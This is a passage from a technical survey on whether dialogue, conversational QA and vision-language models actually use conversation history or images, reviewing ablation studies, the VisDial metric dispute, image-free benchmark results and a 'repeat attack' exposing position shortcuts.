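To examine what the models had learned, the team also froze each one, fed it text from eight tasks, and trained a small classifier to solve the tasks from the model's internal representations. If the classifier can tell from them whether a speaker is unhappy, the model must have retained some information about mood. Training on ordered rather than shuffled conversations improved average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The paper misprints one average, 63.8%, as 53.8%, which makes one gap look like 11 points. The team concluded that the models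 learned essentially everything from shuffled conversations that they learned from ordered ones.

The average hides differences between the tasks. Two of the eight, including sorting questions by the type of answer they need, use single messages and so have no turns to order. Another is identifying the topic of a conversation, which is usually clear in any order, and the shuffled models did at least as well on it in all six comparisons. But the ordered models were better at judging sentiment in multi-turn conversations in all six, by 2.5 to 6.8 points. In the experiment in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, shuffling also mainly harmed the conversations whose turns depended most on earlier ones. Its main effect was that later turns referred back less to people and things already mentioned.

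O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, turned the idea of training on changed text into a measure of lost information. They trained a separate model on each kind of changed text and calculated

share of information lost = (L_changed − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

Here L is the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. L_full is the loss of a model given the earlier text intact, L_changed of one given a changed version, and L_none of one given none of it. The share is 0 if the change removes nothing the model could have used, and 1 if the changed text helps the model no more than having no earlier text.

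They trained models with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on Wikipedia articles. Shuffling all the words in a stretch of text removed 41% of the information usable for predicting the next 256 tokens. Shuffling words only within groups of three removed 14%, although this can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed 13%. The same deletions did far more damage when the team made them only at test time, as Sankar and colleagues had done. A model can therefore react strongly to a change that removes little useful information.

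### Rewarding a model for reacting

If ordinary training produces models that neglect the history, a different training objective might help. *Learning from Perturbations* introduced one in 2021, called inverse adversarial training. Adversarial training usually teaches a model to give the same output after a small change to its input, while the inverse version teaches it to give a different one. The reward for a reply is its log-probability after the original history minus its log-probability after a changed one, a difference researchers also use to measure context dependence. A generic reply therefore gets little reward. If the difference is below a set margin, the method also penalizes the model for giving the reply a high probability after the changed history.

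After this training, changing the history raised a transformer's perplexity on DailyDialog by 3.69 on average, compared with 2.71 before. This is weak evidence of a better model, because the training directly rewarded such increases and the results varied widely between runs. Stronger evidence is that paraphrasing the history without changing its meaning raised perplexity by 0.77, almost the same as the ordinary model's 0.75, so the model had not become more sensitive to every change. Twenty graduate students who chatted with the models rated the consistency of the replies with the conversation at 3.05 out of 5, up from 2.69.

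One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the method. A speaker asks how long the drive to London will take, and later asks whether the other person has seen the company car. The ordinary model replies that it doesn't know what the speaker is talking about. The new model replies, "No, I don't think we can arrive on time." This reply takes account of the drive but doesn't answer the question about the car. The reward depends on how much the history affects a reply's probability, but a reply can use the history in the wrong way.

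### Did the models ignore the history?

Sankar and colleagues concede the obvious objection that their models were small. They write that their transformer was much smaller than those used for translation because a full-sized one overfitted all four datasets, meaning that it learned the training conversations too closely to do well on new ones. They also accept that their models may not have been the best available, but defend them as common baselines. The pretrained models of 2020 were larger but also had only two layers.

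Another objection is that if a person's reply would have been just as predictable without the history, a model can ignore the history and predict the reply equally well, so its perplexity shouldn't rise when the history is shuffled or deleted. The paper acknowledges this problem in other fields, citing reading tests that systems could often pass without the question, but it doesn't check how much the replies in its own four datasets depend on earlier turns. The same doubt led to a dispute over datasets of conversations about pictures.

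Some evidence supports this objection for chat. In *An Empirical Study on Context Length for Open-Domain Dialog Generation*, Shen and Lin (2024) varied how many earlier messages a small transformer and the pretrained 12-layer version of GPT-2 received on DailyDialog and Persona Chat. For both models, going beyond five messages on DailyDialog or nine on Persona Chat barely improved predictions or made them worse. Since the larger model stopped benefiting at about the same point, the limit probably has more to do with the conversations, or with perplexity as a measure, than with two-layer networks. *CHARP* (2024) reports a similar result for FaithDial, a dataset in which each reply draws on a supplied piece of knowledge. Older turns were largely irrelevant to producing the reply, which the paper attributes to how annotators wrote the data.

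Shen and Lin also found that the best number of messages differs from one reply to the next. Choosing it separately for each reply lowered GPT-2's perplexity on DailyDialog by 0.51. This doesn't by itself show that deleting history often helps, because they tried every length and kept the one that best predicted the real reply. The full history was one of those lengths, so this method couldn't raise perplexity, and part of the gain would appear even if the differences between lengths were noise.

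The transformer was largely insensitive to word order but could still have used what people said. On DailyDialog, shuffling the words raised its perplexity by 0.15, while deleting the nouns raised it by 2.60. Sankar and colleagues partly accept this, suggesting that transformers may learn something like a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order. Such a model could tell a conversation about a silk coat from one about a bicycle, but it would fail when two conversations contain the same words and call for different replies, as "my sister has the allergy, not my brother" and "my brother has the allergy, not my sister" do. Average perplexity can hide such failures, especially if they are rare in the data.

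### Later tests on larger models

No published study seems to have repeated all ten changes on a large language model. Researchers have more often removed messages from real chats, but a few have tried some form of shuffling.

Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model Ernie on role-play in Chinese. They scrambled only the example dialogues in the prompt, not the live conversation. With five examples, shuffling the turns had little effect on GPT-4 and Ernie and slightly improved GPT-3.5's replies. Shuffling the words lowered GPT-4's quality score from 0.235 to 0.201 and Ernie's from 0.487 to 0.433, while GPT-3.5's did not fall. The models may have used the examples mainly as samples of style and vocabulary, so this doesn't show how they would treat a scrambled history. *Word Order's Impacts* (2024)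 scrambled text that ChatGPT had to restore or continue. It found that ChatGPT did use word order, though losing it mattered less in some datasets than in others.

When a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the order of the evidence, the test can be reversed, since a model's answer should stay the same after a shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reordering turns in synthetic dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of answers from Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models. On other dialogues, LLM judges found changes in content in 50% to 85% of cases, depending on the judge and the model. The paper puts these results in an appendix because the scoring methods differed too much for a firm conclusion. Still, they suggest that the order of turns affects large models' replies.

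Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024), in *MORTAR*, come closest to a modern version of the 2019 experiment. They took 500 conversations in which one person asks another a series of questions about a story, and shuffled, deleted or repeated some of the questions while keeping the story in the prompt. They tested eight models, from Qwen2 with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, and looked at the answers instead of perplexity.

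It is hard to know which answers should change. "How old is he?" refers to Alex when it follows a question about Alex, but a shuffle may put it after a question about Bob. Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question so that it made sense alone, once using the original history and once using the changed one. The answer should stay the same if the same fact would answer both versions, but it should change if they became "How old is Alex?" and "How old is Bob?" In its two main checks, the team used another model to measure how similar in meaning the new answer was to the correct answer to the original question.

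GPT-5 got 5.8% of the original questions wrong and failed 20.7% of the checks after the changes. In 4,107 failures, the question still meant the same but GPT-5's answer was wrong, including some questions it had already got wrong in the original conversation. In 5,036 failures, the question now seemed to mean something else but GPT-5's answer still matched the original correct answer. If the checks were reliable, these would mostly be cases of context insensitivity, but in a hand-labelled sample, about a fifth of the questions that the procedure marked as having a new meaning had kept the old one. Two of the researchers examined 120 failures of all kinds, from all the models, and judged 75.8% to be genuine.

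The smallest model gave the original correct answer after the meaning had changed in only 2,485 cases, about half as many as GPT-5. Guo and colleagues take the higher share of these failures among larger models as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem. But a model fails this check only if it gives the original correct answer, and the smallest model got 42% of the original questions wrong. For example, a model that says Alex is 40 when he is 12 passes even if it says 40 again when the question is about Bob.

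## Answering questions about a picture without the picture or the dialogue

The 2019 experiments with small dialogue models did not show how many of the replies needed the history. Researchers studied this more closely for VisDial, a set of conversations about photographs, after a program that used neither the photographs nor the conversations did surprisingly well on one of VisDial's measures.

### Ten questions and a hundred candidate answers

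Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) introduced the VisDial dataset in *Visual Dialog*. They paired crowd workers in a live chat. One worker saw a photograph and its caption, while the other saw only the caption and asked ten questions to help imagine the scene. Version 0.9 contains about 1.2 million question-answer pairs about 123,000 photographs.

A model receives the photograph, the caption, the earlier questions with the worker's answers, and a new question. It ranks 100 candidate answers, one of which is the worker's own. The others include answers to the 50 most similar questions about other photographs and the 30 most common answers in the dataset, such as "yes" and "white". Random answers make up the rest.

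*Mean rank* is the average position of the worker's answer. Lower is better, and a random order would give 50.5. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average of the reciprocal, one divided by the answer's position, so its maximum is 1. Moving the answer from second place to first raises the reciprocal by 0.5, while moving it from 40th to 20th raises it by 0.025.

*Generative* models learn to write answers, and they rank the candidates by the probability they assign to each. *Discriminative* models learn only to pick from a list, and they usually score higher because they can exploit regularities in how the team built the lists.

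The team expected the dialogue to matter, since 38% of the questions contain a pronoun and "What is she doing?" may be unclear without the earlier turns. In their ablations, it helped little. A simple generative model that received only the question had an MRR of 0.505. Adding the photograph raised this to 0.520, and also adding the history did not change it. Designs that handled the history more carefully did somewhat better, and the best generative model reached 0.526. The history included the photograph's caption, so part of that small gain may come from the caption rather than the dialogue.

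### Matching questions to answers

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, went further and left out both the picture and the dialogue. Their program uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936, and works in three steps.

1. It turns each question and each answer into a list of 300 numbers by averaging ready-made numerical representations of the words.
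2. From the training pairs, it learns two matrices, W_Q for questions and W_A for answers, that make corr(W_Qᵀq, W_Aᵀa) as high as possible, where q and a are the lists for a question and its answer.
3. For a new question, it applies the matrices to the question and to all 100 candidates and ranks the candidates by how closely they match the question.

For "What colour is the bear?", the program's top choices were "White and brown", "Brown and white" and "Brown, black & white". It had learned what answers to such questions look like but had no information about this bear. Training it took two seconds on an ordinary processor.

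The table compares it with three neural models of the time that used the photograph and the history, and with three baselines from the original VisDial work. All the neural models in the table are generative.

| Method | Input | Mean rank | MRR | Worker's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCIAE-G-DIS | Question, photograph, history | 14.23 | 0.547 | 44.4% |
| CoAtt-GAN | Question, photograph, history | 14.43 | 0.558 | 46.1% |
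| HREA-QIH-G | Question, photograph, history | 16.79 | 0.524 | 42.3% |
| CCA | Question | 16.21 | 0.304 | 16.9% |
| Simple neural model | Question | 17.89 | 0.505 | 39.8% |
| Answers to similar questions | Question | 18.93 | 0.457 | 35.9% |
| Popularity of each answer | None | 26.50 | 0.374 | 23.6% |

CCA had a better mean rank than one of the neural models and was about two places behind the other two. Massiceti and colleagues concluded that people could "exploit" correlations between questions and answers in VisDial to do well without the photograph. They also argued that ranking is a poor test because many candidate answers are equally good. For example, CCA ranked the worker's answer to "Does she have long hair?", which was "No", 41st. Its first three choices were "No, it is short hair", "Short" and "No it's short".

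### The dispute over the metric

Three of VisDial's creators, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), replied in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*. They accused the critics of cherry-picking mean rank and ignoring every other measure. The table supports them, since CCA did worse on MRR than a method that ranks answers by popularity without looking at the question.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other because mean rank penalizes a few very low positions heavily. Suppose one model puts the right answer first half the time and 33rd the other half, while another always puts it 17th. Both have a mean rank of 17, but their MRRs are 0.515 and 0.059. CCA was more like the second model, in that it seldom put the worker's answer far down the list but also seldom put it first.

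Das and colleagues added that the original VisDial work had already reported how well models did with the question alone. They also defended a new measure, *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which gives credit for every acceptable answer. Annotators judge all 100 candidates, and r_i is the share of them who accept the candidate that the model ranked in position i. The score is

NDCG = [Σ r_i / log₂(i + 1)] / (the highest value this sum could have)

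where the sum runs over the first K positions and K is the number of candidates that at least one annotator accepted. Good answers near the top therefore count most, but the exact wording of the worker's answer no longer matters.

In an appendix added after the rebuttal, Massiceti and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to recommend CCA for the task. They said that ranking the worker's answer low proves little if other candidates answer the question equally well. But NDCG accounts for other good answers, and CCA still scored only 0.35 on version 1.0 of the dataset, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 for two neural baselines with worse mean ranks.

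Their later paper, *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020), also supports this conclusion. It had models produce answers instead of ranking them, and compared each one with all the answers people had accepted, about 13 per question. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 1, CCA scored 0.27 and the neural models scored between 0.48 and 0.71. Word overlap is a rough guide to correctness, but CCA also scored worse than the neural models on most of the other measures.

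The rebuttal was therefore right that CCA scored far below the best models, but a good score on VisDial is still weak evidence that a model uses the photograph or the dialogue, as the critics argued. The simple neural model in the table is better evidence of this than CCA. It saw only the question, yet it reached 96% of the MRR of the best generative model in the original work. Das and colleagues never disputed that result, and their rebuttal concedes that VisDial "likely has many biases and trivial correlations" for models to pick up on.

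### A guessing game with one input destroyed

In 2017, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues tested models trained on VisDial in a different task, in *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*. Two programs play a game in which the questioner sees only a caption and has to identify the photograph it describes. The answerer sees both the caption and the photograph, and answers the questioner's questions for ten rounds. The score is the percentage of about 40,000 photographs that match the questioner's guess less closely than the correct photograph does, so chance is 50%.

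The researchers corrupted one input at a time. With all inputs intact, the score was 93.1% after one round and 92.6% after ten. Replacing the photograph with random noise lowered the ten-round score by 0.4 points. Replacing the words with random ones lowered it by 0.8 points for the answers, 3.0 for the questions, and 40.1 for the caption, which brought it almost to chance. The caption had already supplied nearly all the useful information, and the dialogue added none.

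The team also swapped "yes" and "no" in the answers, which is closer to changing a single fact than using random words is. The score changed by less than 0.3 points, although such answers made up 37% to 45% of the total.

These results count against the questioner more than the answerer. The photograph can influence the guess only through the answers, so if the questioner hardly uses the answers, replacing the photograph with noise can't make the guess much worse. In one of the printed games, the questioner asked about a man's hat in all ten rounds. When noise replaced the photograph, the answer flipped, but the ranking of the photographs didn't noticeably change. The answerer's replies did depend on its input, but the score for the whole game didn't show this.

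### Which questions need the dialogue

None of these experiments established how many VisDial questions need the earlier turns. In *History for Visual Dialog*, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) investigated this by showing crowd workers 1,035 questions with the photographs but without the dialogue, and asking whether they could answer them. Three workers judged each question, and the team kept the 885 on which at least two agreed.

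The workers said they could confidently answer 594 questions (67%) from the photograph. For 97 (11%), they wanted to know what the speakers had discussed before. For the rest, they needed common sense (94), had to guess (59), could not answer (34), or found the question irrelevant to the photograph (7).

This 11% is far below the 38% of questions that contain a pronoun. One reason is that "it" in questions like "Is it sunny?", which are common in VisDial, doesn't refer to anything in the dialogue. The photograph can also make clear who a pronoun refers to, as when someone asks "Is he wearing a hat?" and only one man is visible. However, the workers reported only whether they felt able to answer. If a photograph shows two women, a worker might confidently describe the wrong one, so the true share could be higher than 11%.

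Agarwal and colleagues then compared a model that received the question and photograph with four versions that also received the history. They first trained all five to pick the worker's answer, then fine-tuned (further trained) them on annotators' ratings of the candidate answers for 2,000 questions. The table shows MRR and NDCG multiplied by 100.

| Questions and stage of training | NDCG without history | NDCG with history | MRR without history | MRR with history |
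|---|---|---|---|---|
| All validation questions, before fine-tuning | 59.9 | 60.2–62.4 | 59.7 | 61.3–64.4 |
| All validation questions, after fine-tuning | 70.8 | 70.8–72.2 | 37.3 | 40.2–44.1 |
| The 97 that need history, before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 53.0–55.5 | 55.6 | 58.5–62.3 |
| The 97 that need history, after fine-tuning | 58.7 | 59.9–62.9 | 36.2 | 37.9–39.7 |

On the 97 questions, every version with history did better than the model without it on both measures. After fine-tuning, the best version gained 4.3 points of NDCG, compared with 1.4 on the whole validation set. These models did use the dialogue, but averaging over all questions largely hid the effect.

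The pattern is less clear in MRR. After fine-tuning, history raised MRR by at most 3.5 points on the 97 questions and 6.8 on the whole set, where most questions supposedly don't need it. The small sample may partly explain this. The history also contains the caption, and it shows how a particular worker phrases answers, which could help a model choose between "no" and "nope" without giving it any information about the scene.

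The team also tried 76 dialogues from a dataset about what pronouns refer to. After fine-tuning, the model without history had a higher NDCG on these dialogues than three of the four versions with history. Looking for pronouns was evidently a poor way to find questions that need the dialogue.

### How the metric rewarded safe answers

Fine-tuning raised NDCG by an average of 11.7 points but sharply lowered MRR. The models had learned to favour safe answers such as "I can't tell", which annotators often accept but the worker rarely wrote. Agarwal and colleagues listed one fine-tuned model's first choices for the 97 questions, and at least 13% were noncommittal. Such generic replies score well on NDCG for the same reason that crowd workers rated GenericBot's replies sensible.

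Mistakes in the ratings made this worse. Annotators had given the worker's own answer a score of zero for about 21% of the questions used in fine-tuning. After the team corrected these scores and repeated the fine-tuning, one model got better at finding the worker's answer, and its MRR rose from 42.4 to 46.9, but its NDCG stayed at 72.2.

### Ignoring the history and not needing it

An average score can't show whether a model ignores the history or the questions seldom need it. Suppose 11% of questions need the history, and a model that ignores it scores 50 percentage points lower on those questions than one that uses it. Over the whole dataset, the difference is only 0.11 × 50, or 5.5 points.

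Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, derive a similar result for training. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest average loss a model can reach from the question alone is H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. With the image as well, it is H(A|Q,V). The cost of ignoring the image is therefore

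H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

which is the information the image adds about the answer. If this is close to zero, training gives a model almost no reason to look. The same argument works for the dialogue D, where the cost of ignoring it is I(A;D|Q,V). A dataset that seldom needs the history is therefore a poor test of whether models use it, and also a poor way to teach them to.

### Current models without the image

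Current vision-language models, which take both images and text, face the same problem with newer benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This percentage overstates the problem, because most of the questions are multiple choice and models can get some right by guessing. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random. But guessing doesn't explain all of the results. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without the images and 62% with them.

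The same team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. The model received no X-rays, but it outscored every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

To make the test fairer, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% of MicroVQA. But the filter also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark even if every question needed the image. *DatBench*, also from 2026, applies a filter of this kind using 27 models and reports that over 70% of the examples in its "General" category were answerable without the image.

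Ahmed and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of benchmark matters. They tested the same five models on ten sets of questions, with and without images. The averages for four of the sets are below.

| Questions about | Correct without image | Correct with image | Answered without mentioning the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 39% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 33% |
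| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 86% |
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 80% |

Someone who tested these models only on medical cases might conclude that they ignore images, but testing only on documents would lead to the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.5, one of the five models, often returned nothing, so the accuracy figures come mostly from the other four. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) also describes questions that need the image. Models answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

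The last column of the table shows a fault in the models that a better benchmark wouldn't remove. If someone asks what a missing document states, the model should point out that it's missing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failure partly to training data in which the image is always present and always the right one. They trained models on questions with blank or unrelated images, where the correct response was to decline. Before this training, between 45% and 88% of replies to such inputs treated the missing evidence as real. Afterward, between 3% and 18% did. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was valid.

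A test that removes only part of an image can be harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted a random 75% of the tokens that represent each image and found that accuracy on yes/no questions about objects fell by only about 3%. The remaining quarter may still show whether a photograph contains a dog, so this result doesn't mean that the models answered without using the image.

Researchers have also built conversations about images and sound in which the model needs the history to answer. In one task from Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, the user asks a question about one clip, then later supplies another and wants the same question answered about it. In another, the user supplies a new clip but asks about an earlier one. As a control, each model also receives the full question and the right clip directly, to test whether it can answer without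 sorting through any history.

The median accuracy of 13 models was 93.7% with direct input and 72.3% in conversation. While developing the benchmark, the team favoured tasks where history had a measurable effect, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But the questions were clearly answerable, and the models struggled to use the history. When the user asked about an earlier clip in a longer conversation, median accuracy was 78.9% if the newest clip gave little support for a different answer, and 19.9% if it made a different answer plausible.

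## Following the position of the last answer instead of its content

A model can depend heavily on the history and still rely on the wrong feature of it. *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* (Chiang, Ye and Chen, 2020) found this in systems that answer a series of questions about a passage of text. The task is much like VisDial, with a passage in place of the photograph. The models scored far lower without the history, so they would have passed a test that only removed it. But much of the benefit came from the position of the previous answer in the passage.

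### Two datasets of questions about a passage

In *conversational question answering*, a model receives a passage, the earlier questions and answers, and a new question. The two leading datasets date from 2018.

Choi, He and colleagues (2018) built *QuAC*, a dataset of about 98,000 questions, by pairing crowd workers as student and teacher. The teacher could read a section of a Wikipedia article, while the student saw only the section's heading and the article's opening paragraph. The student asked questions, and the teacher answered by selecting an excerpt or marking the question as unanswerable. In one conversation, the student asks about the origin of Daffy Duck, learns that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*, and then asks what he was like "in that episode".

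In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), both workers could read the passage. The answerer wrote a free-form answer and highlighted the text that supported it. CoQA has 127,000 questions, and its answers average 2.7 words, compared with about 15 in QuAC.

Both datasets score answers by word overlap, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "little white kitten" and the model answers "white kitten", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

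Reddy and colleagues also checked whether questions needed the history, which Sankar and colleagues did not do for their datasets. They gave people 300 questions of only one or two words, such as "Where?" People scored 19.9 with no history, 79.8 with one earlier question and answer, and 86.4 with the whole conversation. These questions were unusually dependent on context, whereas 30.5% of a sample of 150 CoQA questions made sense on their own.

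### Keeping the positions and removing the words

Both datasets tie each answer to a stretch of the passage, so an earlier answer can be given to a model by marking those words. When Choi and colleagues marked the last answer in their first model and supplied the turn number, F1 rose from 51.8 to 59.9. Adding the text of earlier questions did not help in initial trials. They also tried a program that chose its answer using only the position of the previous one. It scored 31.8, twice the score of picking a random sentence (15.7) but far below people (80.8).

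Chiang and colleagues tested three systems, all from 2018 and tiny by current standards. The first, from *FlowQA* (Huang, Choi and Yih, 2018), carries its internal representation of the passage over from each question to the next. The second was BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, which received the earlier questions in front of the new one. Both systems received earlier answers only as marks in the passage. The third, SDNet, received earlier questions and answers as text, and Chiang and colleagues added the marks to the passage as well.

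They trained and tested separate versions of each system with the full history, with only the position of the previous answer, and with no history. The position-only version had zeros in place of the words at that position and no earlier questions. The final column below shows how much of the benefit of history remained when only the position was available.

| Dataset and model | Full history | Position only | No history | Benefit kept |
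|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, FlowQA | 64.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 81% |
| QuAC, BERT | 63.6 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 83% |
| CoQA, FlowQA | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.4 | 60% |
| CoQA, SDNet | 76.4 | 74.0 | 68.3 | 70% |

On QuAC, the history raised FlowQA's score by 10.3 points, from 54.1 to 64.4. The answer position alone raised it by 8.3 points, to 62.4, which is 81% of the full gain.

Words and positions partly carry the same information, so the words alone might supply more than the other 19%. When Chiang and colleagues trained FlowQA with the earlier questions but without the marks, it scored 59.3 on QuAC, keeping half of the benefit, and 76.8 on CoQA, keeping 99%. FlowQA hardly needed the marks on CoQA, but on QuAC nothing else in the history could fully replace them.

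There are legitimate reasons why the position of the last answer could help. The zeros hide the previous answer but not the sentences around it, so the mark still shows which part of the passage the conversation has reached. Huang and colleagues found that marking the last answer added 5.2 points on QuAC but only 1.2 on CoQA. They suggested that QuAC's students asked open questions with several valid answers because they couldn't see the text, and that the mark shows which answer the teacher chose. A follow-up question may make sense only in light of that choice.

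### The repeat attack

To test whether the models were simply choosing answers near the mark, Chiang and colleagues changed the positions without changing the content. Their *repeat attack* inserts a second copy of a sentence into the passage, which adds no information but moves the next answer further from the mark. Their example uses a passage about the actor Gary Oldman.

1. One sentence describes his return to prominence in 2004 with a role in the Harry Potter films. The next describes his role in *Batman Begins* a year later.
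2. The first question asks about his comeback role. The answer is the Harry Potter sentence, so the model receives a mark on it.
3. The second question asks whether the article has any other interesting aspects. The reference answer is the Batman sentence, directly after the mark, and both FlowQA and BERT choose it.
4. The researchers insert a copy of the Harry Potter sentence between the two. The mark stays on the original.
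5. They ask the second question again. Both models now give the Harry Potter sentence, although the user has just heard it and asked for something else.

The table shows the effect on all the questions. The researchers trained the models on normal passages and used the attack only in testing.

| Dataset and model | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, FlowQA with marks | 64.4 | 53.3 | 11.1 |
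| QuAC, FlowQA without marks | 59.3 | 56.9 | 2.4 |
| QuAC, BERT with marks | 63.6 | 55.3 | 8.3 |
| QuAC, BERT without marks | 58.0 | 56.5 | 1.5 |
| CoQA, FlowQA with marks | 76.9 | 72.0 | 4.9 |
| CoQA, FlowQA without marks | 76.8 | 72.4 | 4.4 |
| CoQA, SDNet with marks | 76.4 | 71.8 | 4.6 |
| CoQA, SDNet without marks | 75.7 | 70.9 | 4.8 |

The versions without marks serve as a control, since their losses show roughly how much a repetitive passage lowers a model's score for reasons other than the marks. On QuAC, the marks account for another 8.7 points of FlowQA's loss and 6.8 of BERT's. After the attack, both models did worse with the marks than without them, and about as well as versions that had never received any history.

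The attack also did the most damage on questions that followed up the previous one, where the history should matter most. FlowQA's score on these questions fell from 64.0 to 49.5, about twice the loss on other questions.

On CoQA, the attack cost models almost the same number of points with the marks as without them, so it doesn't show that those models relied on position. Chiang and colleagues think this is partly because CoQA's short answers can usually be found within a single sentence. When they shuffled the sentences of each passage, the models without marks lost only 5 to 6 points.

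Looking just after the last answer is often sensible. About 11% of QuAC questions ask for something more of the same kind, and articles tend to keep related facts together, so a person would probably read on from the same place. But a person would skip a sentence that only repeated the previous answer.

### Later studies of shortcuts

The marks also gave the models help they wouldn't have in real use, because the benchmarks mark the correct earlier answers even when the model got those questions wrong. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, replaced the correct earlier answers in QuAC with each model's own. F1 fell from 67.7 to 61.2 for ExCorD, then the best model on QuAC, and from 64.9 to 49.6 for GraphFlow. Part of the drop came from questions that the replacement made invalid, which were 23% of the questions in a sample of ExCorD's conversations. For example, a question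 might mention "this change in crew" when the model's answer had described a different change. But when people held live conversations with the models, GraphFlow was less accurate than a plain BERT model it had beaten on the benchmark.

*On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) tested how well marking earlier answers works on unfamiliar material. A method that marked them with specially trained vectors improved on a model without history by 15.6% on QuAC, but by only 4.6% on average in eight other domains. In those domains, adding the earlier conversation as text gained 11.4%, and marking the same answers with plain text symbols such as "<1>" gained 19.6%. Position can therefore still be a useful clue on unfamiliar material, but much depends on how a model learns to use it.

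Search systems can make a mistake similar to the one in the Oldman example. *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search* (Kim and Kim, 2022) found that retrievers, which look up passages for a conversation, often relied on part of the history and disregarded the latest question. A passage that answers an earlier question can then rank above one that answers the current question. The problem remained in 2024, when *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval* proposed a way to fix it.

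*CHARP* tests for a different shortcut, copying the supplied text while ignoring the conversation. In one example, a user mentions a sister who works for a bakery in France and later asks which other country would offer bakers great opportunities. The supplied text gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, and the right answer is Germany. An easy version of the question names France, while in the hard version the model must find it in the conversation history.

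Human judges accepted 23% of the answers on the easy version and 10% on the hard version from FLAN-base, a small model trained on the FaithDial dataset. Its most common error, in 49% of answers on both versions, was to repeat all the supplied knowledge, including the irrelevant part. Larger models that saw only three examples did much better. Judges accepted 71% of Mixtral's answers on the easy version and 64% on the hard one, and 66% and 56% of ChatGPT's.

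The paper attributes the problem to training on FaithDial, but its comparison using Llama-2-7B gives mixed evidence. On the hard questions, the model repeated everything in 35% of its answers after this training, compared with 9% when it saw only three examples. But it was also right more often after the training, in 27% of answers compared with 13%.

Researchers still use QuAC and CoQA to test language models, as in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026). Models now usually receive the earlier questions and answers as plain text, as in the QuAC test in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). But QuAC's answers are excerpts from the passage, so a model could still find the last answer in the passage and look near it for the next one. The repeat attack could test for this with little change.

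### Why one kind of change is not enough

Deleting the history removes both its words and the positions of earlier answers, so a lower score doesn't show which of them mattered. The size of the drop can also be misleading, because it depends on how the model was trained. When Chiang and colleagues hid the words of earlier answers only during testing, BERT's score on QuAC fell by 11.0 points. When they hid those words during training too, and also withheld the earlier questions, it fell by only 1.4 points.

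A change that preserves the meaning, like the repeat attack, can expose reliance on the wrong feature. But a model that ignores the history will pass any such test, because its answer won't change. *Consistency Training by Synthetic Question Generation for Conversational Question Answering* (2024) trained BERT to keep its answer when irrelevant questions appeared in the history, which improved its performance by 1.8%. Too much of this training could reward a model for ignoring relevant questions as well.

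Changing the meaning of the history detects models that ignore it, but a model that changes its reply may only be reacting to the different wording. *Can Question Rewriting Help Conversational Question Answering?* (2022) reports that one trivial alteration to the text lowered F1 by 9.8 points on CoQA and 10.5 on QuAC. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found a similar problem with measurements taken inside a model, where rewording a text without changing its meaning sometimes shifted the internal representations more than changing the meaning did.

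The two kinds of change therefore need to be tested together. In the Oldman example, the second test could change the first question so that its answer is the Batman sentence. When the user then asks for something else, the Batman sentence would be a poor reply and the Harry Potter sentence a good one. A model that follows the conversation should keep the Batman answer when the passage merely repeats itself and drop it when the user has already heard it. A model that always chooses the sentence after the mark fails the first test, and one that always answers with Batman fails the second.

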